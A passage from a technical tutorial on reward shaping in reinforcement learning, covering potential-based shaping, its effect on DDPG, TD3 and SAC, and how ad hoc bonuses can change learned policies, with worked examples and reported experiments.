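This larger class explains why so many ad hoc terms leave the optimal policy unchanged, but it is hard to use when designing a reward. To check the condition, a designer has to know which actions are optimal under R, and would then have little need to train an agent. The check is practical for the two-state task, which is small enough to solve by hand, but not for a walking robot.

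Some of the permitted changes also depend on exact probabilities. If a robot's foot slips left or right with equal chance, a designer can add 1 to the reward for slipping left and subtract 1 for slipping right. Each action's average reward stays the same, so the Q-values don't change, although the rewards become noisier. But if 60% of slips go left, the same term adds an average of 0.2 per slip and may favor actions that risk one.

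Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem can be severe. For any reward and any two environments, the reward can be changed so that every Q-value in the first environment stays the same, while the average reward in the second takes any chosen value for each state and action where the transition probabilities differ. They mention the move from simulation to the real world as an example of two slightly different environments. The risk arises if the agent keeps learning from the same reward on the real robot. Potential-based terms avoid it because they telescope under any transition probabilities.

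Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also safe in this sense. It multiplies every return by the same number, so the best policy remains the best. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two results: for any λ above 0, the reward

λ[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]

has the same optimal policies as R in every environment.

Doubling the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even though it is the same as adding F = R, which is usually not potential-based. This is consistent with the converse of the theorem, because the converse concerns a fixed F that must preserve the optimal policy for every task reward, and here F changes whenever R does.

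### The result in DDPG and TD3

The theorem is about the returns of policies, so it applies to a deep actor-critic method only if the critic learns the new values correctly. If the critic is exact, DDPG's actor makes the same updates with and without the potential, because subtracting Φ(s) from Q(s,a) doesn't change the slope with respect to the action.

Shaping with a potential that depends only on the state leaves the slope of the Q-function with respect to the action unchanged for every policy, not only the optimal one. DDPG's actor follows the critic's local slope, so it can get stuck at an action that is better than its neighbours but not the best. With an exact critic, it gets stuck in the same place with or without the potential. A potential that also depended on the action would change the slope.

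Because of the minimum and the noise in TD3's target, its critics settle on values that can differ from the true Q-values. The shift survives anyway. Suppose Q₁ and Q₂ are the values that the two critics settle on without shaping, and lower both by the potential of the state. If the task continues after this step, the training target with shaping is then

R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ min(Q₁(s′,ã) − Φ(s′), Q₂(s′,ã) − Φ(s′))

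= R + γ min(Q₁(s′,ã), Q₂(s′,ã)) − Φ(s)

Subtracting the same number from both critics lowers their minimum by that number. If their values for exiting from B are 10 and 11, a potential of 5 at B turns these into 5 and 6, and the first critic's value is still the smaller. The noise changes the action ã but not the state s′, so Φ(s′) is the same for every noisy action and cancels. The new target is the old target minus Φ(s), so the lowered critics fit it exactly as well as the old critics fit the old target. The actor follows the slope of Q₁ with respect to the action, which doesn't change because Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action.

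When the task ends, the target has no next-state value, so the shaped target is R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). This equals the unshaped target, R, minus Φ(s) only if the terminal potential Φ(s′) is 0.

### The result in SAC

Shaping with Φ also leaves SAC's ideal policy unchanged, because the shaping terms telescope to −Φ(s₀) whatever other rewards the agent collects, including the entropy bonus. The theorem about optimal policies doesn't cover this case directly, since SAC's ideal policy is usually not optimal for R even without shaping. SAC's Q-values, which count future entropy, also fall by Φ(s).

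The potential therefore multiplies exp(Q/α) by exp(−Φ(s)/α) for every action in the state. This factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1, so SAC's ideal policy gives each action the same probability with or without the potential.

Gleave and Toyer proved this for a temperature of 1, and Skalse and colleagues for any fixed temperature. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) also showed that potential-based shaping preserves stochastic optimal policies, and applied the shaping to soft Q-learning, a relative of SAC. For continuous actions, the sum over actions becomes an integral, and the factor cancels in the same way.

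The result also holds for a practical SAC actor that can only output a Gaussian. Lowering Q by Φ(s) adds Φ(s) to the actor's loss. The actor's weights don't affect Φ(s), so the same Gaussian remains best.

In the two-state task with α = 1, a potential of 5 at B lowers the values of both actions there, from 10 to 5 for exiting and from about 8.2 to 3.2 for returning. The gap between them stays the same, so the agent still exits about 85% of the time.

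The bonus of 1, by contrast, lowers this to about 66%, which illustrates a general result. Skalse and colleagues showed that, for a policy of SAC's type at a fixed temperature, only two kinds of change from the larger class remain safe: potential-based shaping and changes that keep the average reward of each action the same. In an environment without randomness, the second kind can only alter the rewards of transitions that never happen, so potential-based terms are the only additions that leave SAC's ideal policy unchanged, even in a single fixed environment.

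How much this matters depends on how the trained agent chooses actions. In the two-state task, an agent that always takes its most likely action exits with or without the bonus, but one that samples its actions wastes time at A more often with the bonus than without it.

### Reward scale and temperature

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change the optimal policy in DDPG and TD3 if the critic is exact. Doubling the reward, for example, doubles every Q-value and the critic's slope, but the same action still has the highest Q-value in each state. In SAC with a fixed temperature, rescaling the reward changes the optimal policy.

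Take a single choice between two actions, where one is worth 1 more than the other. SAC's ideal policy picks the better action with probability

1/(1 + exp(−gap/α))

With α = 0.5 and a gap of 1, this probability is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Doubling all the rewards increases the gap to 2 and the probability to 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.98. Halving the original rewards lowers it to about 0.73. The probability depends only on the ratio of the gap to α, so doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving α, and doubling both the rewards and α has no effect.

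When the agent makes several choices in a row, its Q-values also include the entropy it expects to collect later. Gleave and Toyer note that rescaling the reward therefore rescales the differences between the actions' Q-values only approximately. Larger rewards still usually make the policy less random. In the two-state task with α = 1, the probability of exiting from B rises from about 85% to about 98% when the task reward is doubled.

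SAC's automatic temperature adjustment can undo this by doubling α when the rewards double.

With a fixed temperature, a potential-based term can indirectly change SAC's ideal policy through reward normalisation. A large potential can make the returns vary more, because it subtracts different amounts from episodes that start in different states. If the normalisation divisor doubles as a result, the better action's probability in the example with α = 0.5 falls from 0.88 to 0.73, even though the potential cancels. A designer can avoid this by calculating the divisor from the task reward alone.

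## What does potential-based shaping change if the optimum stays the same?

Potential-based shaping changes the value estimates from which learning starts. In tabular Q-learning, it has the same effect as adding the potential Φ(s) to the initial Q-values and training on the task reward alone. The optimal policies stay the same, but the different initial estimates change how the agent explores, so it may find a good policy sooner, later or not at all before training ends.

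### The same updates from a different start

Wiewiora proved this for Q-learning, which keeps a table with one Q-value for each state-action pair. After every transition, it moves one entry part of the way towards a target. The difference between the target and the entry is the error.

Suppose two learners see the same transitions. The shaped learner starts from a table Q₀ and trains on R + F. The unshaped learner starts from Q₀ + Φ and trains on R. Let Δ(s,a) be the total change in an entry since the start, and suppose it has been the same for both learners so far. On the next transition, the shaped learner's error is

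R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max[Q₀(s′,a′) + Δ(s′,a′)] − Q₀(s,a) − Δ(s,a)

and the unshaped learner's error is

R + γ max[Q₀(s′,a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′,a′)] − [Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s) + Δ(s,a)]

Φ(s′) is the same for every next action a′, so it can move outside the maximum. The two errors are then equal, and both tables change by the same amount. Both changes start at 0, so by induction they stay equal throughout training.

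The proof assumes that the learners see the same transitions, which depends on how they choose actions. The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The two learners therefore act alike if their choices depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. Wiewiora calls such a policy advantage-based. Greedy and ε-greedy policies are advantage-based, and so is SAC's rule, which makes probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α). A rule that made probabilities proportional to Q itself would not be. With Q-values of 10 and 5, it would choose the first action over the second at a ratio of 2:1, but adding 10 to both values would change the ratio to 4:3.

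The two-state task shows how much the initial Q-values can matter. An agent never finds the exit if it starts with every Q-value at 0, always takes the action with the highest estimate, and breaks ties by returning to A. In the shaped version, the same agent has a potential of 5 at B and 0 elsewhere, and each update corrects half the error.

1. Moving from A to B earns a shaping term of 4.5, so the estimate for that move rises to 2.25.
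2. At B the two actions tie at 0, so the agent returns to A. The target is −5 + 0.9 × 2.25, or about −3, and the estimate for returning falls to about −1.5.
3. On its next visit to B the agent exits, because the estimate for exiting is still 0.

With a potential of −5 at B, the signs reverse. Returning to A now earns a shaping term of +5, the estimated value of returning rises to about 1.5, and the agent circles forever. The optimal policy is to exit in both cases. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) states more generally that policies trained with potential-based terms converge to the same optimum as the unshaped policy but differ from it during learning.

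Wiewiora used the equivalence to warn that a potential can also slow the search, because it moves the initial values up or down. If those values are too high, trying an action lowers its estimated value, so the agent tries others next. In a deterministic environment, the time such an agent takes to reach a goal grows polynomially with the number of states and actions, but it can grow exponentially when the initial values are too low.

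### What carries over to a neural critic

When Q-values are stored in a table, Wiewiora suggested dropping the shaping term and initializing the Q-values with the potential Φ instead. This is harder with a neural network because its outputs share weights. A designer could train the network to output Φ before the task begins, but later updates would affect the pretrained weights differently from random ones.

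Potential-based shaping is exactly equivalent to adding a fixed offset b(s,a) = Φ(s) to the critic network's output and training on the task reward alone. The network gets the same errors as it would from training on R + F without the offset. Its gradients are also the same, because Φ has no trainable weights. The actor's update doesn't change either, because Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action.

Shaping DDPG, TD3 or SAC with a fixed potential is equivalent, at every training step, to adding a fixed offset to the critic's output, provided that both runs use the same initial weights and random numbers, the potential is 0 where the task ends, and the program does not rescale rewards. The offset is therefore a deep critic's closest equivalent to Wiewiora's initialisation.

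The offset also determines what the network has to learn. *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* (2021), which applies shaping to planning problems and not to continuous control, describes a shaped agent as learning the difference between the optimal value function and the potential. In the two-state task, these are the values the network must fit once the actor is optimal:

| Potential | A: go to B | B: return to A | B: exit |
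|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 5 at B | 9 | 3.1 | 5 |
| 100 at B | 9 | −91.9 | −90 |
| 9 at A, 10 at B | 0 | −1.9 | 0 |

The gap between exiting and returning is 1.9 in every row, but it is harder to learn when the values span a wider range. With a potential of 100 at B, the values span about 101, so an error of 2% of that span is larger than the gap. In the last row, the values span only 1.9.

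A potential that roughly follows the true values leaves the network a smaller, flatter function to learn. If the potential has sharp edges where the true values are smooth, the network has to learn those edges with the opposite sign to cancel them. Wiewiora suggested that shaping might help agents with a limited representation of the state, because the potential can be any function of the state, including one that the agent's representation cannot express.

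### The ideal potential

Ng and colleagues proposed the optimal value function, V*, as a potential. The average shaped reward for action a in state s is then

E[R + γV*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

V*(s) is the value of the best action in s, so this is 0 for every optimal action and negative for every other. In the two-state task, going from A to B earns 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. At B, exiting earns 10 − 10 = 0 and returning earns 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9.

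The immediate reward is now enough to identify the best action, so the agent no longer has to predict what will happen many steps later. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which Westenbroek and colleagues used this property to train a controller on real hardware with a discount factor of 0. They shaped the reward with a value function from simulation. When that value function was too inaccurate, they had to raise the discount factor.

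The zeros hold only if the agent acts optimally afterwards. Early in training, the critic estimates the values of an actor that still makes mistakes. If the agent flips a coin at B, the shaped value of going there from A is about 7.6 − 9 = −1.4.

In practice the designer doesn't know V*, so the potential has to be an estimate. *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* uses heuristics that count the remaining steps to a goal and converts the count to a discounted value before using it as the potential. Even a perfect count needs this conversion because V* discounts later steps. With a reward of −1 per step, a state 20 steps from the goal has a value of −20 without discounting but about −8.8 with γ = 0.9.

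Bahrpeyma traces the automatic construction of potentials to Marthi (2007), who obtained a potential by solving a simplified version of the task. Other methods use the agent's own value estimate as the potential, which creates a feedback loop because the agent learns that estimate from shaped rewards.

Even the exact V* does not guarantee fast learning. In the 25 by 25 grid where Müller and Kudenko used it as the potential, success depended on the initial Q-values. Their explanation starts from the first update. If every estimate starts at the same number Q₀, the first target is R + F + γQ₀. The update raises the estimate only if

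R + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

With γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 1, the threshold is 0.05. Optimal actions receive a reward of 0, so the update lowers even their estimates, and the agent has to try every action. With Q₀ = −1, the threshold is −0.05. If the reward for reaching the goal is 1, a wrong move in the far corner of such a grid has a penalty of less than 0.01, so the update raises its estimate and the agent tends to repeat the mistake. According to Müller and Kudenko, the best initial value is slightly below 0. The agent then clearly prefers the first optimal action it tries in each state.

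### Adding a constant to the potential

A designer can't easily choose the initial outputs of a deep critic. Müller and Kudenko proposed moving the potential instead:

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) − b/(1 − γ)

for every state except those that end the task, where the potential stays at 0. This adds b to the reward on every ordinary step and b/(1 − γ) on the last one. The preferences among non-terminal states stay the same, and so do the optimal policies. Setting b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where r is the usual reward per step, makes actions look good or bad according to the potential alone, apart from the moves that end the task.

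They first tested this with tabular Q-learning on a grid, using a potential based on distance to the goal. When the environment gave a reward only at the goal, the agent learned the optimal route within 250,000 steps only if b matched the initial Q-values. With a wrong b, its performance did not improve, even though the potential was a perfect guide to the goal in every run.

With a reward of −1 per step and the right shift b in the potential, agents either learned very fast or did not learn at all. When γ = 0.95 and Q-values start at 0, the shift that cancels the −1 per step also adds 20 to the last reward of an episode. Müller and Kudenko gave this bonus at time limits as well as at the goal, and some agents kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out.

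They then tested the shift with DQN, averaging ten training runs for each setting. On Mountain Car, where every step gives a reward of −1, the potential was the car's speed. Only b = 0 and b = 1 worked reliably, and b = 1, which cancels the step penalty, worked better. On Cart Pole, where a cart balances a pole and every step gives a reward of 1, any b of 0 or less led to faster learning than no shaping, while any b above 0 kept the score close to zero. These experiments support the explanation about initial values, but DQN has no actor, so they don't show how large the effect is in DDPG, TD3 or SAC.

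*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* provides evidence for TD3, arguing that adding a constant to the reward is equivalent to changing the critic's initial values. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.5 from every reward lowers the values by 50, but a new critic's outputs still start near 0. Actions the agent has tried then get lower estimates than those it hasn't, which encourages exploration. Adding 0.5 has the opposite effect.

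The TD3 experiments tested these shifts together rather than one at a time. The agent had three critics that trained on the same data with −0.5, 0 and +0.5 added to the reward, and each actor update used one of them at random. This agent outperformed standard TD3 on all five simulated robots, with ten runs on each. It also beat a version with three unshifted critics on most of them, so the shifts seem to have helped beyond the benefit of having more critics. In offline learning, where an agent trains on a fixed dataset and can't check its estimates by trying new actions, a positive shift helped and a negative one hurt.

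Müller and Kudenko point out that these shifts differ from a shifted potential in the last reward of an episode, which changes by the same constant as the others instead of by b/(1 − γ). This difference can change the optimal policy when a task can end.

### Small improvements and the discount in F

A constant shift can't remove another weakness, which affects any smooth potential. Suppose an action raises the potential by a small amount δ. The shaping term is γ(Φ(s) + δ) − Φ(s), which is negative whenever

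δ < Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ

With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 100, the agent receives a negative shaping term for any improvement smaller than about 1. With a negative potential, it receives a positive term for small setbacks. Müller and Kudenko, building on Grześ and Kudenko (2009), note that no smooth potential avoids both errors. They used an exponentially growing potential so that, with the right constant shift, the smallest improvement that earns a positive term no longer depends on the current potential.

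A robot that acts 100 times a second changes its state only slightly at each step, so it can run into this problem often. The potential-based theorem still holds, because the agent recovers the difference later. But early in training, the critic predicts later rewards poorly, and the immediate rewards favor the wrong actions.

Jeon and colleagues found that the discounted form made training unstable, and used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead. Juliani and colleagues also list a shaping discount of 1 among their settings, while SAC's own discount was 0.99. Removing γ means that the term no longer has the potential-based form, as Jeon and colleagues acknowledge. The difference is easy to see:

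Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets doesn't change the optimal policy. The rest is an ad hoc bonus for every step that ends in a state with a high potential. When γ = 0.99, the bonus is only 1% of the potential, but the agent can collect it at every step. If the potential stays near 100, the discounted bonuses add up to about 100.

In the two-state task with a potential of φ at B, the undiscounted term reduces the advantage of exiting over returning from 1.9 to 1.9 − 0.09φ. When φ is 5, the advantage is 1.45. When φ is above about 21, circling becomes the optimal policy.

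### SAC with three learned potentials

Juliani and colleagues built their 18 SAC tasks by hiding different sensor readings in six simulated environments, four with walking or hopping robots and two with a robotic hand. They derived their potentials from recorded data. Most of that data came from agents that could see the hidden readings. This makes the recordings misleading, since a recorded action may have worked because of something the new agent can't see.

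They compared three ways of turning these recordings into a potential:

- **CQL** (conservative Q-learning) estimates values from fixed data and keeps its estimates low for actions the data does not support.
- **T-REX** learns a reward function from demonstrations. Juliani and colleagues used that reward directly as the potential.
- **The causal bound**, their own method, estimates an upper limit on the optimal value of each state.

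The causal bound treats the recorded outcome of an action as reliable only to the extent that the earlier agent chose it. If the earlier agent took action a in state s with probability p, the estimate for that action is

p × [recorded reward + γ × value of the recorded next state] + (1 − p) × [highest possible reward + γ × highest possible value]

and the bound is the largest such estimate over all actions. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) had introduced this kind of potential for smaller problems. They proved a better performance guarantee for a learner that explores by giving uncertain actions the benefit of the doubt, which is not how DDPG, TD3 or SAC works. For continuous control, Juliani and colleagues replaced several parts of the formula with approximations. For example, they used the best of the nearby states they sampled in place of the best state anywhere. The trained network is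 therefore not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

The table gives each method's average score relative to unshaped SAC, followed by its returns on three versions of Hopper, a one-legged robot. Each return is the highest average the method reached during training, with the standard deviation between runs.

| | Unshaped SAC | CQL | T-REX | Causal bound | Recurrent SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, 18 tasks | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 1.29 | 1.93 |
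| Median, 18 tasks | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 0.89 |
| Hopper, thigh angle hidden (dimension 2) | 1450 ± 1123 | 1096 ± 481 | 1344 ± 628 | 2762 ± 836 | 2432 ± 1067 |
| Hopper, forward velocity hidden (dimension 5) | 3321 ± 136 | 1038 ± 19 | 2862 ± 838 | 3183 ± 518 | 2878 ± 573 |
| Hopper, dimensions 7 to 10 hidden | 372 ± 19 | 422 ± 43 | 367 ± 62 | 1442 ± 1449 | 3468 ± 124 |

Recurrent SAC uses no shaping, but its network has a memory, which can help it infer the hidden readings from earlier observations. It has by far the highest mean because it did extremely well on a few tasks, but its median is below that of ordinary SAC. It performed poorly on the more complex robots. Its results come from three runs per task, while those of the other methods come from five.

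The causal bound matched or beat unshaped SAC on 15 of the 18 tasks, though the margin was often small. Its mean score relative to unshaped SAC is 1.29, but it falls to 1.14 without one task, Hopper with dimensions 7 to 10 hidden. On that task, the causal bound scored almost four times as much as unshaped SAC, but the standard deviation was as large as the score.

The agent with the causal bound learned faster on Hopper without forward velocity. It passed a return of 3,000 after about 400,000 steps, compared with almost 900,000 for unshaped SAC, though its best score was slightly lower. On the door-opening task, the two agents had similar best scores, but by the end of training unshaped SAC had dropped to 71, while the agent with the causal bound still scored 1,289, with a standard deviation of 1,252. When the observations left out all of Hopper's joint angles and the angle of its torso,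 neither agent learned a useful policy.

The CQL potential made SAC worse on 12 of the 18 tasks. On Hopper without forward velocity, the return fell from 3,321 to 1,038. All five runs did about equally badly (standard deviation 19), so a few unlucky runs can't explain the drop.

Juliani and colleagues tried scaling factors of 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for the shaping term and kept the best one for each environment. For the causal bound, this was 0.1 on Hopper, Walker2D and the two hand tasks, and 0.001 on HalfCheetah and Ant. Unshaped SAC has no such setting, so the shaped agents had an extra chance to do well, though CQL still fell behind.

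Second, the paper proves invariance for the discounted form, but the experiment used a shaping discount of 1, so it did not strictly preserve the optimal policies. Third, the theorem requires a potential of 0 in terminal states, which Hopper reaches when it falls. The paper does not report whether the program used 0 there.

CQL's poor results could therefore have two causes, which the experiment can't separate. The potential may have misdirected learning without changing the best policy, or the leftover bonus may have changed which policy was best. Müller and Kudenko's first grid experiment has no mismatched discount, so its potential-based term preserved the optimal policy. The term still left the agent without a good policy in some runs, even though the potential was V* itself.

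### Potential-based and direct shaping on a humanoid

Jeon and colleagues compared potential-based shaping with ordinary bonuses on a simulated humanoid robot learning to run. They used PPO rather than DDPG, TD3 or SAC. The task reward was mainly for matching a commanded speed and turning rate, with penalties for faults such as high torques and falling. They added three shaping terms to encourage the robot to keep its body upright, keep its body at a height of about 0.6 metres, and keep its legs symmetrical and pointing forwards.

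One group of agents received these hints as a bonus at every step for being in a good posture. A second group's bonus was the change in the same quantities from one step to the next. A third group trained without hints. Each group had ten runs, and Jeon and colleagues compared the groups by task reward alone.

All three groups reached similar returns. The agents with potential-based shaping learned slightly faster and finished with slightly higher returns, but Jeon and colleagues call the improvement marginal. These agents also had about half as much variance between runs as the other groups. The agents without shaping often ran with their legs turned inwards and fell in fast turns, and both kinds of shaping corrected these problems.

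The direct bonuses had a stronger influence on the final gait. Agents that received them ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while agents with potential-based shaping averaged 0.639 metres. The latter used the target height as a guide during training but did not have to keep to it afterwards, and they earned more task reward.

Direct and potential-based shaping differed most clearly when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its normal value. When direct bonuses were large, agents maximised them at the expense of running. The bonus for staying upright did the most damage, since a running body naturally leans and sways. The potential-based terms worked across most of the range.

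The missing discount matters less here than it could have for Juliani and colleagues. At normal weights, the three potentials sum to at most 6, so the leftover bonus is at most 0.06 per step, while the rewards for speed and turning can reach 15.

Juliani and colleagues, by contrast, found that their SAC agents were sensitive to the scaling factor, with best values that differed by a factor of 100 between environments. One likely reason is that Jeon and colleagues used hints with a small fixed range as potentials, whereas a learned value function sums rewards over many steps and can be far larger. The algorithm may also matter, because the potentials largely cancel in PPO's multi-step sums and an accurate value estimate removes most of what remains. SAC's critic has to fit Q − Φ from single steps, so a potential ten times larger gives it a larger function to learn and more room for error.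 Jeon and colleagues' finding that the weight hardly matters is therefore weak evidence that a designer can skip tuning it in DDPG, TD3 or SAC.

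## When does an ad hoc bonus change what the agent learns?

An ad hoc bonus changes the optimal policy when an agent can gain more from the bonus than it loses in task reward by doing something other than the task. In the two-state task, this happens once the bonus for arriving at B exceeds about 2.11. A smaller bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it can still keep an agent from finding it.

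### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used Sarsa(λ), an on-policy method that learns Q-values, to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, as quoted in a course presentation of Ng and colleagues' paper, progress towards the goal earned a reward and moving away from it cost nothing. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually solved the task.

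To see why circling earned reward, suppose the bonus equals the distance gained toward the goal, with no penalty for moving away. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, the bicycle gets about 40 metres closer to a distant goal during half of each lap and 40 metres farther away during the other half, so the agent earns about 40 per lap. Potential-based shaping would also subtract the 40 metres lost.

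DeepMind (2020) describes a similar failure in Coast Runners, a boat-racing game. The agent was supposed to finish the race as quickly as possible, but it also received a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. This extra reward changed the optimal policy to going in circles and hitting the blocks repeatedly.

### When circling beats exiting

In the two-state task, let b be the bonus for each arrival at B. An agent at B that exits receives 10. An agent that circles forever gets nothing for the step to A, then b for the step back to B, and so on:

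0.9b + 0.9³b + 0.9⁵b + … = 0.9b/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 4.74b

This is more than 10 when b is above 1.9/0.9, or about 2.11.

| Bonus b | Exit at once | One lap, then exit | Circle forever | Task return of the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8.1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 9.0 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 2.2 | 10 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 10.8 | 14.2 | 0 |

The best policy either exits without making any laps or never exits, because each lap returns the agent to B with the same choice. The task return therefore drops from 10 to 0 as soon as b passes the threshold. At b = 2.2, the agent gives up the whole task reward to raise its training return by about 0.4.

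A bonus just below the threshold makes the task harder to learn. At b = 2, exiting is worth 10 and returning is worth 9.9, so a critic error just over 0.1 can make the wrong action look better. Without the bonus, the error would have to exceed 1.9.

As b grows, SAC's ideal policy changes gradually, and it starts to favor circling at a smaller bonus than a deterministic actor does. With α = 1, its most likely action at B switches from exiting to returning once b reaches about 1.49, because each return to B also brings more entropy bonus. At b = 2, where exiting is still optimal for DDPG and TD3, SAC's ideal policy exits only about 29% of the time. If the trained agent samples its actions, its expected task return from B is about 6.8, compared with 9.7 without the bonus. With α = 0.1, the switch comes at b ≈ 2.05, close to the threshold for a deterministic actor.

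Designers can prevent endless circling by giving the bonus only once per episode. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that such a milestone bonus can't accumulate but can still change which route is best. In the two-state task, an agent that starts at A collects the one-time bonus on its way to the exit, so nothing changes. An agent that starts at B has to make a lap to collect it, and will do so if b is above 2.11. It then exits, so it loses 1.9 in task return instead of 10. The state must also record whether the agent has already received the bonus. Otherwise the critic is trained on two different rewards for the same transition and learns a mixture of them.

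### How much task return can a small term cost?

If F is never larger than ε in absolute value, a policy that is optimal for R + F loses at most

2ε/(1 − γ)

of task return, compared with a policy that is optimal for R.

To prove this, let π* be optimal for R and π̂ be optimal for R + F. Write V_R and V_F for the expected discounted sums of R and F from the same starting state. Since π̂ is optimal for the sum of the two rewards,

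V_R(π̂) + V_F(π̂) ≥ V_R(π*) + V_F(π*)

Moving the terms around gives

V_R(π*) − V_R(π̂) ≤ V_F(π̂) − V_F(π*)

The left side is the loss in task return. On the right, each sum of F lies between −ε/(1 − γ) and ε/(1 − γ), because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so the two sums differ by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

The same argument applies to an agent that doesn't reach the optimum. If its return under R + F is within δ of the best possible, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) + δ in return under R. For SAC with a fixed temperature, adding the entropy bonus to R throughout the proof gives the same bound, with the loss measured by SAC's entropy-regularized objective.

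No smaller bound holds for every task. Suppose an agent chooses once between two loops and stays in the chosen one forever. At every step, the first loop gives a task reward just under 2ε and a shaping term of −ε, while the second gives no task reward and a shaping term of +ε. The second loop is slightly better under R + F, but choosing it lowers the discounted task return by almost 2ε/(1 − γ).

The bound grows with the time horizon because the agent can collect F on more steps. The table shows the bound for a shaping term between −0.01 and 0.01, along with the bonus at which circling becomes optimal in the two-state task. That bonus is 10(1 − γ²)/γ for any discount factor γ.

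| Discount factor | Largest possible loss | Bonus that makes circling optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.11 |
| 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 0.999 | 20 | 0.02 |

If the only task reward is 1 for reaching a goal, no policy can lose more than 1. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for this shaping term once γ reaches 0.98, even though the term adds only a hundredth of the goal reward at each step. In the two-state task with γ = 0.999, an agent gives up a reward of 10 for a bonus of just over 0.02 per lap, because it can collect the bonus hundreds of times before discounting makes it negligible.

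A designer who raises the discount factor should therefore recheck the shaping terms. In their work on fast humanoid training, Seo and colleagues found that γ = 0.97 helped with simple walking tasks and γ = 0.99 helped with tracking recorded human motion. For penalties of the same size, the possible loss is three times larger at 0.99 than at 0.97.

The actual loss is often far below the bound. If the best action in every state beats all others by more than 2ε/(1 − γ), the optimal policy can't change. In the two-state task the margin is 1.9, so this rule guarantees safety only for shaping terms below 0.095, while the bonus for arriving at B is harmless up to 2.11. The rule is stricter because it covers the worst case, where the term helps the wrong action and hurts the right one at every future step. The bonus at B comes only on every second step and stops once the agent exits.

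With continuous actions there is usually no such margin, since an action very close to the best one is almost as good. Suppose a single action a has a task value of −10(a − 1)², so a = 1 is best, and the designer adds an energy penalty of 0.1a². The best action moves to about 0.99, which changes the optimal policy but lowers the task value by only about 0.001. If the penalty is 10a², the best action moves to 0.5 and the task value falls by 2.5.

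Ad hoc reward terms in DDPG, TD3 and SAC often change the optimal policy. An energy penalty almost always changes it slightly, so a designer has more reason to ask how much the penalty reduces task return than whether the policy stays exactly the same.

### Leaving out the discount factor

If a shaping term is the sum of a potential-based term and another term, only the other term can change the optimal policy, so the loss bound needs to count only that term. For example, leaving γ out of the shaping term adds a bonus of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the correct form.

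In the two-state task with a potential of φ at B, this is a bonus of 0.1φ for each arrival at B. With b = 0.1φ in the loop calculation, circling becomes optimal once φ exceeds 21.1.

If all potentials lie between 0 and M, the extra bonus is at most (1 − γ)M per step and adds up to at most M. The omission can therefore lower task return by at most M, whatever the discount factor.

Rewarding a robot for progress can change what it learns. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate a robot's progress on a task from camera images, from 0 at the start to 1 at success. They warn that naively adding dense rewards can change the optimal policy, so that the robot pursues rewards from intermediate steps over the task itself.

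Suppose a designer sets the potential to twice the progress score. The reward for success is 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the potential is 0 once the task ends. A robot that is 90% done has a potential of 1.8 and can either finish or hold still.

| | Finish now | Hold still forever |
|---|---|---|
| Correct term | 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 | −0.018 per step, −1.8 in total |
| Without the discount factor | 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 | 0 |

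The correct shaping term slightly penalizes the robot for every step it holds still, and over time the discounted penalties add up to the whole potential. If γ is left out of the term, there is no penalty, so the robot does better by never finishing.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) trains a potential on a vision language model's judgments of which of two images looks closer to the goal. The potential never exceeds 0.9 and reaching the goal earns 1, so the final step still has a positive reward. Because the shaping term includes γ, policy invariance doesn't require this limit, but the limit gives the agent an immediate reason to finish. In the progress example, the same limit would make finishing better than holding still even without γ.

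Müller and Kudenko built on an earlier method that used such a learned score directly as the reward, so errors in the score could change the task itself. They argue that when the score serves as a potential, errors only reduce the gain in learning speed. Such errors do leave the optimal policy unchanged, but Müller and Kudenko's earlier grid experiments showed that they can sometimes harm learning more than this.

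### Distance rewards with DDPG

Andrychowicz and colleagues ran the best-known test of dense rewards with DDPG. Their method, hindsight experience replay (HER), stores each transition again with a different goal, such as the place where a pushed box ended up, so an attempt that missed its target becomes a successful example for another. DDPG with HER solved pushing, sliding and pick-and-place almost perfectly with only a success-or-failure reward.

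They then replaced the success-or-failure reward with

λd(s)ᵖ − d(s′)ᵖ

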